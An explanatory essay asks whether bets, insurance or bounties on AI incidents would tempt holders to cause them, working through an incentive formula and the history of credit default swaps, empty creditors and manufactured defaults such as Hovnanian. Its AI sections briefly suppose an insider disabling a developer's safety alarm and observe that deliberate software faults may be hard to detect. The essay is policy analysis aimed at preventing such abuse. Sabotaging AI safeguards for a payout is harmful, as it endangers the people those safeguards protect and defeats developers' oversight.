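# Would contracts that pay out on AI incidents give their holders a reason to cause them?

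## When a contract rewards its holder for a bad event

Under a contingent contract, one party owes another money only if a stated event, called the reference event, happens. The reference event might be a house fire, a bankruptcy, a hurricane or an election result. People sign these contracts to pass a risk to someone better able to bear it, or to bet. The party who collects has some reason to welcome the event, and may decide to cause it if they can. The best-documented modern examples involve credit default swaps, which compensate their buyer when a named borrower defaults. Some lenders who held these swaps stood to gain from a borrower's bankruptcy.

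Contracts on AI failures raise the same worry. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or fails in a way its developer must report. A bet, an insurance policy, a catastrophe bond or a bounty can pay out on one. Whether holders would have a reason to cause such incidents depends on the contract's terms and on what the holders are able to do, and much of the answer can be calculated.

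### Who pays whom, and on what

An insurer collects a premium and pays the policyholder if a specified misfortune causes the policyholder a loss. Liability insurance covers what a policyholder owes to people it has harmed, so an AI developer's liability insurer would pay after a court or settlement made the developer responsible for an accident.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something outside it, such as a share price, an interest rate or an event. Neither side needs to own that thing or be harmed by it. In a credit default swap (CDS), for example, the protection buyer pays the protection seller a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the named borrower defaults. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US derivatives. According to its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the term "swap" in the statute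 it enforces can cover any agreement for a payment that depends on an event with possible economic consequences.

An event contract trades on a prediction market and pays a fixed sum if its event happens and nothing otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes the standard case, in which a "Yes" contract pays its buyer $1 if the event occurs before a certain date and a "No" contract pays its buyer $1 if it does not. A "Yes" price of $0.60 suggests that traders put the chance at 60%. A private bet works the same way but is not traded on a market.

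Investors in a catastrophe bond pay up front and earn interest. If the specified disaster strikes before the bond matures, they lose some or all of their money to the bond's sponsor, usually an insurance company that needs cash for claims. A bounty's sponsor promises a reward to whoever finds or reports a fault, so the reference event is something the claimant does on purpose. Short sellers have no contract that names a bad event. They borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later, and they profit if some misfortune has lowered the price.

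A homeowner's fire insurance helps cover the loss of the house, but a neighbour who paid $50,000 for a contract worth $1 million if the same house burns would profit from the fire. The neighbour has a naked position, meaning a contract that pays on an event that would cause its holder no loss. Insurance law prevents this by requiring policyholders to have a real stake in what they insure, while derivatives markets generally have no such requirement. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that prediction markets should follow the insurers' approach and refuse to list contracts whose outcome a participant can materially influence. They include "sabotage-payoff" contracts on events such as a website outage, a cancelled flight or a blackout, because employees and sometimes outsiders can cause them. A contract on an AI incident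 looks much like one on a website outage.

### Hoping, neglecting and causing

Moral hazard is the tendency of a protected party to take less care because someone else bears the loss. For example, a driver with full theft cover may stop locking the car. Older insurance usage also applied the term to fraud and "temptation", as McCaffrey (2016) recounts in *The morals of moral hazard*, and critics still find it vague and value-laden. But carelessness and deliberate harm, such as arson, need separate names because a contract can encourage one without encouraging the other.

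Suppose three people each hold a contract that pays if a particular AI developer reports a serious incident. One follows the news and hopes for an incident, which may be distasteful but changes nothing. Another is an engineer at the company who notices that an alarm has stopped working and keeps quiet. The third, also an engineer there, switches off a working alarm. Keeping quiet takes no effort and may never be discovered, while switching off an alarm takes some effort and probably leaves a trace.

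### The incentive condition

Call the payout *N*, the holder's own loss from the event *L*, and the probability the holder can add *d*. Acting costs *c*, the chance of getting caught is *q*, and the penalty in that case is *F*. If the event has probability *p* when the holder does nothing, the holder's expected gain from it is *p*(*N* − *L*). If the holder acts, that becomes (*p* + *d*)(*N* − *L*), less the cost *c* and the expected penalty *qF*. Subtract the first amount from the second and *p* drops out. A holder who cares only about money therefore gains by acting if

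*d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*

This inequality is the incentive condition. The price of the contract does not appear in it because the holder has already paid it and cannot recover it by behaving well. The penalty *F* has to include everything the holder would suffer if exposed: fines, prison, loss of reputation, and loss of the payout where the seller can refuse to pay a cheat.

A hypothetical contract costs $50,000 and pays $1 million if a named AI developer reports a serious incident this year. The chance of such a report is 5%, so the price equals the expected payout. The holder knows a way to raise that chance to 60%, an added probability *d* of 0.55. Doing so would cost $50,000 and carry a $2 million penalty if discovered.

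| Holder's own loss (*L*) | Chance of getting caught (*q*) | Expected gain, *d*(*N* − *L*) | Expected cost, *c* + *qF* | Net result of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.1 | $550,000 | $250,000 | +$300,000 |
| $0 | 0.3 | $550,000 | $650,000 | −$100,000 |
| $1 million | 0.1 | $0 | $250,000 | −$250,000 |

A holder who would lose nothing from the incident and has a one in ten chance of getting caught expects to make $300,000 by causing it. The holder breaks even if the chance of getting caught is one in four, and expects to lose money if it is three in ten. A holder who would lose $1 million from the incident has no reason to cause it even if detection were impossible, because the loss would cancel the payout and the act would still cost $50,000. A loss smaller than the payout can also remove the incentive. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, a loss of about $545,000 is enough.

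Too much insurance has the opposite effect. Macey and Enriques use the example of fire insurance for 200% of a house's value, which the law does not allow. With that much cover, *N* − *L* equals the full value of the house, so the owner has the same reason to burn it down as a gambler with a naked position of that size.

The same inequality covers neglect, but *c* is usually negative because neglect saves money. Suppose the holder with $1 million to lose could cut the chance of an incident from 5% to 2% by spending $10,000 on extra checks. Without cover, skipping the checks would save $10,000 but add $30,000 to the expected loss, so a sensible holder does them. With $1 million of cover, skipping them saves $10,000 and adds nothing to the expected loss. A fully compensated holder therefore has no reason to cause the incident but has a reason to be careless about it, which is moral hazard in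 the strict sense.

How much probability one person can add depends a lot on how narrow the event is. The CFTC worries that trading in contracts on specific unlawful acts could "incentivize criminal behavior", but it sees little such danger in contracts on crime rates across a whole area over a long period. One burglar barely changes a city's annual crime rate. The chance of getting caught also varies. Macey and Enriques point out that a baseball pitcher's deliberate bad pitch looks like any other bad pitch, whereas fixing the result of a reality show is easier to spot. A deliberate software fault may well be just as hard to tell from an accidental one. Regulators can raise *q* by finding out who is trading. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a final rule that will require exchanges to collect identity data on traders in event contracts, whose reporting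 moves to the futures regime from 29 January 2027.

### Means, size and price

The formula applies only to holders who have the means to act, and most people could not make an AI developer report a serious incident. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Market Sabotage is Rare*, looked for people who had sabotaged a firm after betting against its shares and found very few. He concludes that successful sabotage seems limited to individuals who trade with their own money, do the harm personally and feel fairly safe from detection. His cases would not include undetected sabotage, so the true number could be higher. His explanation is still plausible, because each accomplice or outside backer is another person who might talk.

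A seller can also keep the position small. A smaller contract reduces the holder's gain from acting but not the cost or the penalty, so in the example with *q* = 0.1, acting is profitable only if the payout is above roughly $455,000. A seller who limits cover to $400,000 removes the incentive, unless the holder can buy more of the same cover from someone else. Macey and Enriques include position limits among the safeguards that might make an otherwise suspect event contract acceptable.

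Higher prices can prevent sabotage, but largely by ending trade for everyone. A seller who was certain that the buyer would cause the incident would charge $600,000, and at that price the buyer's plan would lose $250,000. But sellers can rarely tell a saboteur from an honest buyer, so they charge everyone a price based on the average risk. If a share *s* of buyers are saboteurs, the fair price is $50,000 plus *s* times $550,000. The plan in the example stays profitable until the price reaches $350,000, which sellers would charge only if they believed that about 55% of buyers were saboteurs. Honest buyers, whose expected payout is still $50,000, would have left long before that. As they leave, the share of saboteurs among the remaining buyers rises, the price rises with it, and trading may stop altogether.

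A manipulator may also tamper with the record or figure that settles the contract instead of causing the event. The term "outcome manipulation" covers both. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that tampering with settlement lowers what ordinary traders can expect to collect and damages price discovery in the market that supplies the settlement price. The incentive condition is the same as for sabotage, though *c* and *q* may both be much lower.

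### Who would prevent it

Any contract of this kind raises four questions: who gains if the event happens, who can cause it, what they would lose by causing it (including any penalty), and who has a reason to prevent it.

The seller of the invented contract has a reason to prevent the incident, because the seller owes $1 million if it occurs. If the holder were about to raise the chance from 5% to 60%, the seller's expected loss would rise by $550,000. A seller who learned of the plan would profit from any countermeasure that restored the old odds for less than that, and no court would punish the seller for taking it. Often, though, the seller will not learn of the plan or will have no access to the developer's systems. And where thousands of small traders share the other side of a contract, each has too little at stake to act.

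Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled employees who bet on whether a company project will finish on time and can also work to raise or lower the odds. Each further change in the odds takes more effort than the last. Each employee works toward the outcome they bet on, so part of the two sides' effort cancels out and is wasted. The market price reflects the net effect.

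Some net push usually does remain. If two traders are equally averse to risk, it is toward the event whenever the market price implies a probability below one half. This is because a push of a given size changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%, and for an unlikely event the believer's estimate is nearer to 50% than the sceptic's. If the believer ends up at 20% and the sceptic at 5%, the price settles near 10%. In the model, the amount each will pay for one more push is proportional to the gap between their own estimate and the price, about ten percentage points for the believer and five for the sceptic. Most contracts on serious AI incidents would concern unlikely events, so the imbalance would favour the incident. But the model assumes that pushing is equally hard and risky in both directions. In reality only a saboteur risks prison, which could easily reverse the result.

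A second person who can influence the outcome may not resist manipulation either. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) analysed two people who trade one after the other with an automated market maker, a program that takes the other side of every trade, and then settle the result by voting. The market maker covers both traders' winnings but has no vote. If the first trader thinks the second is likely enough to trade too, she moves the price only part of the way, to 75% under one of the paper's pricing rules. This leaves the second trader enough profit that he pushes the price the rest of the way and votes as she does, whatever his private information. In one numerical case, a 5% chance that he would trade was enough to make this her best strategy.

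## Credit default swaps and lenders who gain from bankruptcy

A credit default swap (CDS) covers a stated amount of a borrower's debt, called the notional amount. Suppose a fund buys protection on $100 million of a manufacturer's bonds for 3% a year. The fund pays the seller $3 million a year until the contract expires or the manufacturer has a "credit event", the CDS market's term for the reference event. Bankruptcy and missed debt payments are both credit events. When one happens, the fees stop and the seller owes the fund the difference between the debt's face value and what it is still worth.

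The recovery value is what the debt is still worth. Bidders set it in an auction of the defaulted bonds, generally within thirty days, as Mengle explains in *The Empty Creditor Hypothesis* (2009). If the bonds fetch 40 cents on the dollar, the swap's seller pays 60% of $100 million, or $60 million.

### A lender's choice with and without swaps

A company that cannot pay its debts often tries to avoid bankruptcy through a restructuring, typically by asking bondholders to exchange their bonds for shares, or for new bonds that are worth less or fall due later. Bankruptcy is slow and expensive, so the lenders as a group often do better to accept. Suppose they would get 70 cents per dollar of debt in an exchange and 40 cents in a bankruptcy. The table shows what a lender with $100 million of bonds ends up with, ignoring the fees it has paid for the swap and any value the swap keeps after a restructuring.

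| CDS held | After a restructuring | After a bankruptcy | Gain from bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $40 million | −$30 million |
| $100 million | $70 million | $40 million + $60 million = $100 million | +$30 million |
| $200 million | $70 million | $40 million + $120 million = $160 million | +$90 million |

A lender with no CDS prefers the restructuring, but one with $100 million of CDS prefers the bankruptcy, even though it has insured no more than the company owes it. The lender's preference switches at $50 million of CDS, where both outcomes are worth $70 million to it.

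A lender with more CDS cover than debt can also profit from a bankruptcy. Suppose a company owes it $100 million and is about to repay in full. With $200 million of CDS, the lender would get $160 million if the company went bankrupt instead. With $100 million of CDS, it would get $100 million either way, so it would have no reason to bring down a company that can pay.

These sums assume that the swap pays after a bankruptcy but not after a restructuring, which is how most US contracts work. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body where Mengle was head of research, writes the standard terms. Under them, a restructuring counts as a credit event only if it binds every holder of the debt, so an exchange offer, which binds only the bondholders who accept it, does not count. North American contracts listed restructuring as a credit event until April 2009, when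 ISDA's "Big Bang" protocol removed it. Even before then, no out-of-court restructuring of a US company had ever triggered a payment, according to *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps* (Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel, 2016). Standard European contracts still cover restructuring.

Having the swap cover restructuring as well reduces the incentive to prefer bankruptcy but doesn't always remove it. If the swap also paid the 30 cents per dollar that lenders lose in the exchange, the lender with $100 million of CDS would get $100 million in both cases and have no reason to prefer either. The lender with $200 million of CDS would still prefer bankruptcy, because it would get $160 million from that and $130 million from the restructuring.

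### The empty creditor

Hu and Black (2008), in *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II*, coined the term "empty creditor" for a lender who has hedged the risk of a loan but keeps the legal rights that come with it. Loan contracts and bankruptcy law give lenders votes in proportion to what the company owes them, on the assumption that lenders want their money back. A CDS lets a lender pass the risk to someone else and keep the votes. In Hu and Black's example, an investor holds $200 million of a company's bonds and $500 million of CDS. The investor would collect $200 million if the company paid its debt, but $380 million if it failed and the bonds recovered 40 cents on the dollar.

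Lenders have considerable power over a company in financial trouble. They can refuse to waive a breach of the loan terms, to lend again when a loan falls due, or to accept an exchange offer. If the company misses a payment, they can force it into bankruptcy. In bankruptcy, a reorganisation plan ordinarily needs the support of two-thirds of each class of debt, so an investor with one-third of a class can block it unless the judge overrides the vote.

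Most of these acts are lawful and cost almost nothing, so the right-hand side of the incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*, is close to zero for a lender who refuses the exchange. An arsonist with the same payout would have to weigh the risk of prison. In bankruptcy, the lender with $100 million of CDS receives a payout *N* of $60 million and loses *L* = $30 million on its bonds compared with the exchange. If its refusal raises the chance of bankruptcy by even one percentage point, it gains $300,000 on average.

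How much one lender's refusal raises the chance of bankruptcy depends on what the other lenders do. In 2009, AbitibiBowater, a Canadian paper company, needed holders of 97% of a bond issue to accept its exchange offer, so anyone holding a little over 3% could stop the deal. The company got 54% and went bankrupt (Peristiani and Savino, 2011, *Are Credit Default Swaps Associated with Higher Corporate Defaults?*). Commentators largely blamed bondholders with large CDS positions, some of whose swaps were about to expire. But the offer fell so far short that no small bondholder's refusal could have changed the outcome. Bondholders without CDS also have a reason to refuse such offers, because if enough others accept, those who refuse keep their original claim on a healthier company.

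Hu and Black could document little because lenders rarely have to disclose their hedges. They wrote "We simply don't know" about how common empty creditors were. Their companion article, *Debt, Equity, and Hybrid Decoupling* (2008), relies partly on rumours and on conversations with practitioners. One bankruptcy judge told them of a junior creditor who complained that the court had valued the company too highly, although a lower value would have hurt the creditor's own claim. A hidden bet against the company would explain the complaint. They also report rumours that some hedge funds favoured the 2005 bankruptcy of Tower Automotive because they had bet against its debt. One of the funds, Silver Point, told the *Wall Street Journal* that its policy was not to use a loan to push a company into bankruptcy while betting against that company.

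Mengle's reply for ISDA is strongest on what happens after a bankruptcy filing. The filing is the credit event, and the swaps settle within about a month. After that, a hedged lender who still owns bonds wants to recover as much as possible, like any other lender. Votes on a reorganisation plan usually come after settlement, so hedged lenders are mainly a danger in the talks before the filing. Mengle doubts that the danger is serious there either, and says it is unclear how an investor could make bankruptcy more likely except by failing to support a restructuring, though that was Hu and Black's main worry.

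His point about price is stronger. By November 2008 a buyer of CDS on Abitibi had to pay 83% of the notional amount up front, plus 5% a year. For $10 million of cover the upfront payment was $8.3 million, so the buyer could make at most $1.7 million even if the bonds became worthless. Excessive cover is therefore very expensive for anyone who waits until a company is obviously failing, but this does not restrain a lender who bought early.

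### Why some cover can help the borrower

An empty creditor is bad for a company that needs leniency on its debt, but Bolton and Oehmke (2010) point out in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* that it can also help a company get a loan. In their model, a borrower may default strategically: it has the cash but claims not to, and no court can check. The lender's only threat is to shut the company down, which would recover very little, so the lender usually settles for less than it is owed. Lenders foresee this and lend less, so some worthwhile projects never get funded. A lender with CDS loses less from a shutdown, so it can credibly refuse to settle. The borrower then has less to gain by lying and can borrow more.

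Lenders buy too much cover. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A company owes $100 million that it cannot pay this year, and closing it would raise $40 million. If it stays open, there is a 75% chance that it will be able to pay the lender $80 million next year and a 25% chance that it will be able to pay $60 million. Both sides learn which before they negotiate. The company then makes an offer, and the lender accepts if it is at least as good as closing the company and collecting on the swap.

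Suppose first that the swap would pay $20 million. The lender will accept $60 million, which the company can pay in both cases. The company survives, so the swap never pays out and its fair price is zero.

Now suppose the swap would pay $40 million. The lender holds out for $80 million and gets it in the good case. In the bad case the company can offer only $60 million, so the lender closes it and collects $40 million from the closure and $40 million from the swap. Since the swap pays out a quarter of the time, its fair price is $10 million. That leaves the lender with $70 million, $10 million more than with the smaller swap. But a quarter of the time, a company that could have paid its lender $60 million is closed for $40 million, an expected loss of $5 million. The company gives up the $15 million it would otherwise have expected to keep, of which $10 million goes to the lender and $5 million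 is lost through closure.

The seller's price accounts for the closures it expects the contract to cause, and the lender still buys the contract because the profit comes from the borrower. Bolton and Oehmke conclude that a CDS market produces more bankruptcies than would be best, even after allowing for the extra lending it makes possible. They nevertheless oppose taking votes away from hedged lenders or making every CDS cover restructuring, because either rule would also remove the protection against strategic default. They prefer disclosure, which would let a borrower write a limit on CDS into the loan contract.

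### Whether companies with CDS fail more often

This is hard to measure because investors want protection on companies they expect to weaken. Such companies would fail more often than others even if no lender misused a vote.

Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2012), in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, studied 901 North American companies on whose debt CDS trading began between 1997 and 2009. After trading began, the estimated probability of bankruptcy rose from 0.14% to 0.33%, and credit ratings fell by about half a notch within two years. To account for the possibility that CDS trading began on companies already at greater risk, they compared each company with others that looked equally close to default, and separately modelled which companies attract CDS. They still found an increase with both methods. Neither method can correct for bad news that traders knew but the data did not record. Only 60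 of the 1,628 bankruptcies in the sample involved a company with CDS.

Their more persuasive result is that the effect was larger where more of the contracts excluded restructuring. Worried investors would buy either kind of contract, but only those that exclude restructuring give a lender a strong reason to refuse a restructuring.

Peristiani and Savino, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found less consistent evidence among US non-financial companies. They found no significant link between CDS and bankruptcy over 2001–08, but in 2008 alone the odds of bankruptcy for a company with CDS were 2.57 times those of a similar company without. This may be because empty creditors matter most in a crisis, when many companies need concessions at once, or because that year's panic selling hit some kinds of company harder than others. After trying to remove reverse causation and account for forced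 selling, they still found that companies with unusually heavy CDS trading had a higher estimated risk of default. The explanations are hard to separate because the sample has only 43 bankruptcies among companies with CDS, most of them in its last few years.

Another approach is to compare only companies already in distress, which removes much of the difference in risk. Danis, in *Do Empty Creditors Matter?*, estimated that bondholder participation in exchange offers was 29% lower when the company had CDS. The average participation rate was 54%. The published version (2017) covers US offers from 2006 to 2011 and uses ISDA's Big Bang protocol as a natural experiment, because the protocol changed the contracts for reasons unrelated to any one company. The experiment is weaker if no US exchange had triggered a payment before 2009, because the protocol would then have mostly removed doubt about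 a payout that lenders were already unlikely to get.

Lower participation need not end in bankruptcy, because a company can improve its offer. Bedendo and colleagues studied 163 US companies that defaulted between January 2007 and June 2011. Of the companies with CDS, 61% filed for bankruptcy, compared with 60% of those without, and the rest restructured out of court. After controlling for debt and size, they estimated that having CDS raised the chance of a filing by 11 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard error is about two-thirds the size of the estimate, so the data are compatible with either a 20-point increase or a small decrease. The press had blamed empty creditors for five of the bankruptcies in the sample: General Motors, LyondellBasell, Lear, Six Flags and R.H. Donnelley. In every case except R.H. Donnelley, the company's finances alone predicted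 that bankruptcy was more likely than an out-of-court restructuring.

In the same data, lenders recovered more from exchanges at the companies most exposed to empty creditors, after controlling for the type of debt and other differences. This and Danis's result fit the first half of Bolton and Oehmke's argument quite well: hedged lenders bargain harder, and companies often pay more to avoid bankruptcy.

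Mengle's own evidence is weaker. Of 21 companies that restructured out of court between January 2008 and May 2009, 11 had CDS on their debt, so CDS do not make restructuring impossible. But we can't tell whether 11 out of 21 is a high or low share without knowing how many distressed companies with CDS failed to restructure.

*Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Micro-Data* (Degryse, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) gives the best answer to the selection problem, using a 2012 reform of German insolvency law. Before the reform, restructuring was nearly impossible, so in practice a lender with CDS could collect on them only if the borrower went bankrupt. The reform let lenders exchange debt for shares, and because European CDS contracts cover restructuring, they could now pay out without a bankruptcy. The new law applied to every German company, but only those with CDS on their debt had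 empty creditors before it. If empty creditors were adding to the risk of default, that risk should have fallen more at those companies than at others.

Default risk did fall at companies with CDS relative to similar companies without them. The researchers compared 40 companies with CDS to 1,088 without. They averaged each company's probability of default, as estimated by its own banks, over the two years before the reform was announced and again over the two years after it took effect. The average fell from 1.45% to 0.56% for companies with CDS, while it rose from 1.67% to 2.09% for the others. This is a relative fall of 1.3 percentage points, or 2.0 when companies are compared within the same industry. Debt levels did not change differently between the groups, so extra borrowing does not explain the result.

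Most of the effect comes from companies that were already weak. Among the riskiest quarter of companies with CDS, the relative fall was 5.0 points, while the two safest quarters showed no significant change. This makes sense, since a lender's refusal matters little to a company that doesn't need concessions. It also means that the headline figure depends heavily on ten companies.

Degryse and colleagues could also see how much CDS the banks held, whereas researchers in the US studies above had to guess this from whether CDS traded at all. On average, lenders held protection worth 1.4 times what the company owed them, and the effect was larger where they held more. The ratio at the median company was 0.36, low enough that a lender in the earlier example would still prefer a restructuring, but at a quarter of the companies it was above 2.6. Mengle had written that nobody could tell whether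 lenders over-insured at all, but these figures suggest that some over-insured heavily.

One weakness of the study is that it measures banks' opinions of default risk rather than actual bankruptcies. Another is that, even after matching, the companies with CDS were typically about fifty times larger than those without, although the effect remained when the researchers controlled for size. And a lender with cover of 1.4 times its loan would still gain from choosing bankruptcy if its swaps also paid out on restructurings. In the earlier example, the gain would fall from $54 million to $12 million. The price of protection on German companies gives some independent support. It fell by 0.49 to 1.2 percentage points a year relative to companies elsewhere in Europe, even though the swaps now paid out in more situations and so should have cost more.

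However, a 2019 study of similar quality by Caglio, Darst and Parolin, as described by Degryse and colleagues, used data on US banks' actual CDS positions and found no significant effect on borrowers' default risk. On balance, the finding that hedged lenders negotiate harder holds up after accounting for selection. They probably also cause additional bankruptcies among companies already close to failure, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the doubling reported by Subrahmanyam and colleagues can't be attributed to CDS alone.

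### Buyers who have no votes

All of these mechanisms need a lender. A speculator who buys CDS protection on a company without lending to it has at least as much reason to want the company to fail, but has no vote on a restructuring, no loan to call in and no standing in the bankruptcy court. Protection sellers want the company to survive and have no vote either, but they can offer it money. *Dark Knights* (Danis and Gamba, 2019) found that CDS investors were intervening in restructurings more often. In the paper's model, such intervention can partly solve the empty creditor problem.

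A speculator who holds CDS but no bonds can buy enough bonds to influence the vote. If an exchange offer for a $1 billion bond issue needs 97% acceptance, just over $30 million of bonds is enough to block it. At 60 cents on the dollar, those bonds cost about $18 million, and the speculator loses about $6 million on them if the company goes bankrupt and they fall to 40 cents. A speculator with $100 million of CDS would collect $60 million. The speculator has become an empty creditor at a modest cost, though the purchase is wasted if enough other bondholders were going to refuse the offer anyway. A speculator can also pay the borrower to default, as one fund tried to do with the homebuilder Hovnanian.

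An outsider who bets on an AI incident starts, like the speculator, with no rights over the company. There is no equivalent of the $18 million of bonds to buy, because no market sells the right to decide whether a developer's safeguards work. Some employees and contractors do have that control, but using it to cause an incident would at least breach their contracts and may well be a crime, whereas a bondholder who turns down an exchange offer does nothing legally wrong.

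## Defaults arranged for a payout, and defaults paid off to avoid one

GSO Capital Partners, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, began buying CDS on the New Jersey homebuilder Hovnanian in late 2016. Investors doubted that Hovnanian could repay its $369 million of unsecured debt due in 2019, and its unsecured bonds traded at about 60 cents on the dollar. In July 2017 the company refinanced its secured debt, which made it much more likely to repay the unsecured debt, and the unsecured bonds rose almost to face value. GSO, which held $333 million of protection according to Bloomberg's *Solus Says It May Buy Hovnanian Bonds to Cut Loss* (2018), now looked likely to collect nothing.

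GSO then offered Hovnanian a cheap loan if it would default anyway. This was a plan for a manufactured default, in which a borrower that could pay its debt arranges with a CDS holder to default so that the CDS pays out. Most of the public detail comes from one side's account, the *Complaint* (2018) filed by Solus Alternative Asset Management, a hedge fund that had sold protection on Hovnanian.

Under the deal, which Hovnanian announced on 28 December 2017, GSO would lend the company at least $132.5 million for nine years at 5%, when bonds of companies with similarly poor credit ratings yielded about 10.6%. In return, Hovnanian promised to have a subsidiary, Sunrise Trail, buy $26 million of Hovnanian's 8% notes, and then to miss the $1.04 million interest payment due to the subsidiary on 1 May 2018. Standard CDS terms exclude missed payments below $1 million, so this one was just large enough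 to trigger the swaps. The $26 million of notes was just small enough that the default would not let Hovnanian's other lenders demand early repayment. The subsidiary was the only creditor that would go unpaid, and Hovnanian had nearly $500 million in cash.

That default alone would have earned GSO very little. A CDS pays more when the borrower's cheapest eligible bond trades at a lower price, and Hovnanian's bonds were all trading close to face value. At a price of 97 cents on the dollar, GSO's cover would have paid $10 million. Hovnanian therefore also agreed to issue new bonds that paid only 5% and did not fall due until 2040. Analysts expected these to trade at about 50 cents, which would raise the payout to about $166 million. Hovnanian would issue them in part exchange for its old 8% notes. The exchange required holders to hand in at least $140 million of the old notes. GSO owned $126.8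 million of them and agreed to supply 90% of the minimum.

Solus had sold more than $260 million of protection, so with the new bonds at 50 cents on the dollar, it stood to lose about $130 million. It tried several ways to stop the default. One was to lead a group of funds that offered Hovnanian a different refinancing at rates closer to the market's, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Had One Odd Daily Show Moment. Another One Looms*. GSO may have outbid them because it stood to gain more from a default than Solus alone stood to lose.

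In January 2018 Solus sued for securities fraud, comparing the plan to homeowners burning down their own houses to collect the insurance. Blackstone said the suit had no merit and Hovnanian said it had acted properly, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Solus Sues GSO, Hovnanian Over CDS 'Manipulation'* (2018). On 29 January Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused to halt the deal while the case continued, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Blackstone's GSO Cleared for Swap-Triggering Hovnanian Deal*. She did not rule on the fraud claims. In April the head of Solus said he might buy Hovnanian's bonds. Buying enough of the cheapest ones would have raised their price in the auction and reduced what every protection seller owed.

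On 24 April, CFTC staff warned in the *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such events "may constitute market manipulation", without naming Hovnanian. The agency's chairman would not elaborate on what it might do, according to Bloomberg's *Top Swaps Cop Hopes Traders Will Resolve Dispute Over GSO Trade* (2018). It was unclear whether the agency could do much, because by law the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates CDS on single companies. Mondaq's *CFTC Warns That Manufacturing CDS Events May Constitute Manipulation* questioned why the CFTC was involved at all. But the CFTC's former head of enforcement compared manufactured payouts to match-fixing and thought the agency could bring a case, according to *CDS spat, CME's land grab and Mifid problems* (2018).

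GSO and Solus settled at the end of May, just before the grace period for the interest payment ran out (Mondaq, *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol*). The settlement released Hovnanian from its promise not to pay, so no credit event occurred (Clifford Chance, *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing*, 2020).

GSO had made a similar bargain in 2013 with Codere, a Spanish gambling company. It held protection on Codere and offered the company financing in return for a technical default, and the protection sellers lost money. Codere was in some financial distress, whereas Hovnanian was not, as IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud* pointed out. Like Hovnanian later, the radio company iHeartMedia missed a payment on a bond that its own subsidiary held. That default, in 2016, triggered the swaps on iHeartMedia's debt and ended its bondholders'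 CDS contracts. Danis and Gamba note that ending the contracts might have made a later restructuring easier, presumably because lenders who have already collected on their swaps no longer have a reason to hold out for bankruptcy.

### Paying to prevent a default

A protection seller can gain as much from preventing a default as a buyer can from causing one. Amherst Holdings, a small firm in Austin, Texas, showed this in 2009 with a set of subprime mortgage bonds. Mortgages worth $335 million, mostly on homes in California, originally backed the bonds. By March 2009 only $29 million remained, and half of that was in arrears or default. JPMorgan Chase and other banks expected the bonds to become worthless and paid as much as 80 to 90 cents for each dollar of protection, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by the finance blog Calculated Risk (2009).

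In April a loan company called Aurora bought the remaining mortgages at Amherst's request and paid off the bonds in full, which made the swaps worthless. Bondholders received $27 million for bonds the market had valued at about $3 million, according to the *Journal* passages in Investment Linebacker (2009). Amherst did not deny arranging this.

In Econbrowser's *How to lose on a sure-fire bet* (2009), the economist James Hamilton estimated that Amherst had sold about $130 million of cover. If the bonds had failed and recovered $3 million out of $27 million, that cover would have cost its sellers about $116 million. Paying off the bonds cost at most $27 million. Hamilton estimated that Amherst kept about $70 million and that the banks paid perhaps $100 million for nothing. The *Journal* reported much smaller losses, of millions of dollars at JPMorgan and very little at the other two banks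 it named, so either his total is too high or other investors bore most of the loss. HousingWire, however, attributes the sales of cover to Amherst's clients.

The rescue made sense because there was far more cover than debt. A seller that expects a bond to recover 11 cents on the dollar expects to lose 89 cents on each dollar of cover. Repaying the bond in full also costs 89 cents per dollar more than the bond is worth. So a seller that is sure a default is coming gains by paying off the debt whenever it has sold more cover than there is debt outstanding. The high price of the cover limited what the banks could win, but it did not discourage the rescue, because a seller keeps the price whatever happens.

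A seller only needs to keep the borrower from defaulting until the contract expires. Three hedge fund firms, BlueCrest, DW and Saba, had sold protection on the electronics retailer RadioShack. When RadioShack ran into trouble in 2014, they offered it new loans to keep it from defaulting. It went bankrupt in February 2015, after contracts that ran only to December 2014 had expired.

Sellers can also leave a swap with no debt to cover. In 2018 the hedge fund Chatham, which had sold CDS on the newspaper publisher McClatchy, offered the company financing and asked it to move its debt to a subsidiary that the CDS didn't cover. Chatham would have kept collecting fees for protecting buyers against the default of a parent company with no debt. The deal fell through a few months later.

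### How common these interventions were

Danis and Gamba list 13 cases from press reports between 2013 and 2019. Protection buyers intervened in eight of them and sellers in six, with both sides active at Caesars Entertainment and Thomas Cook. In the remaining case, iHeartMedia, the company itself brought about the default. According to a July 2019 webcast they quote, the CFTC knew of six such strategies in the ten years after 2006 and 14 in the following two and a half years, half of them in the last six months. Some of the increase may come from regulators looking harder after Hovnanian. But CDS trading had also moved toward smaller companies, where one fund can more easily buy a large swap position and enough shares or bonds to influence the outcome.

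Whether these interventions do harm depends on who can intervene. Danis and Gamba's model starts from Bolton and Oehmke's trade-off, in which CDS help a company borrow but also cause extra liquidations. In the simplest version, where lenders insure the whole debt and liquidation destroys all the company's value, the company is still better off than without CDS, but in a more general version it can end up better or worse off.

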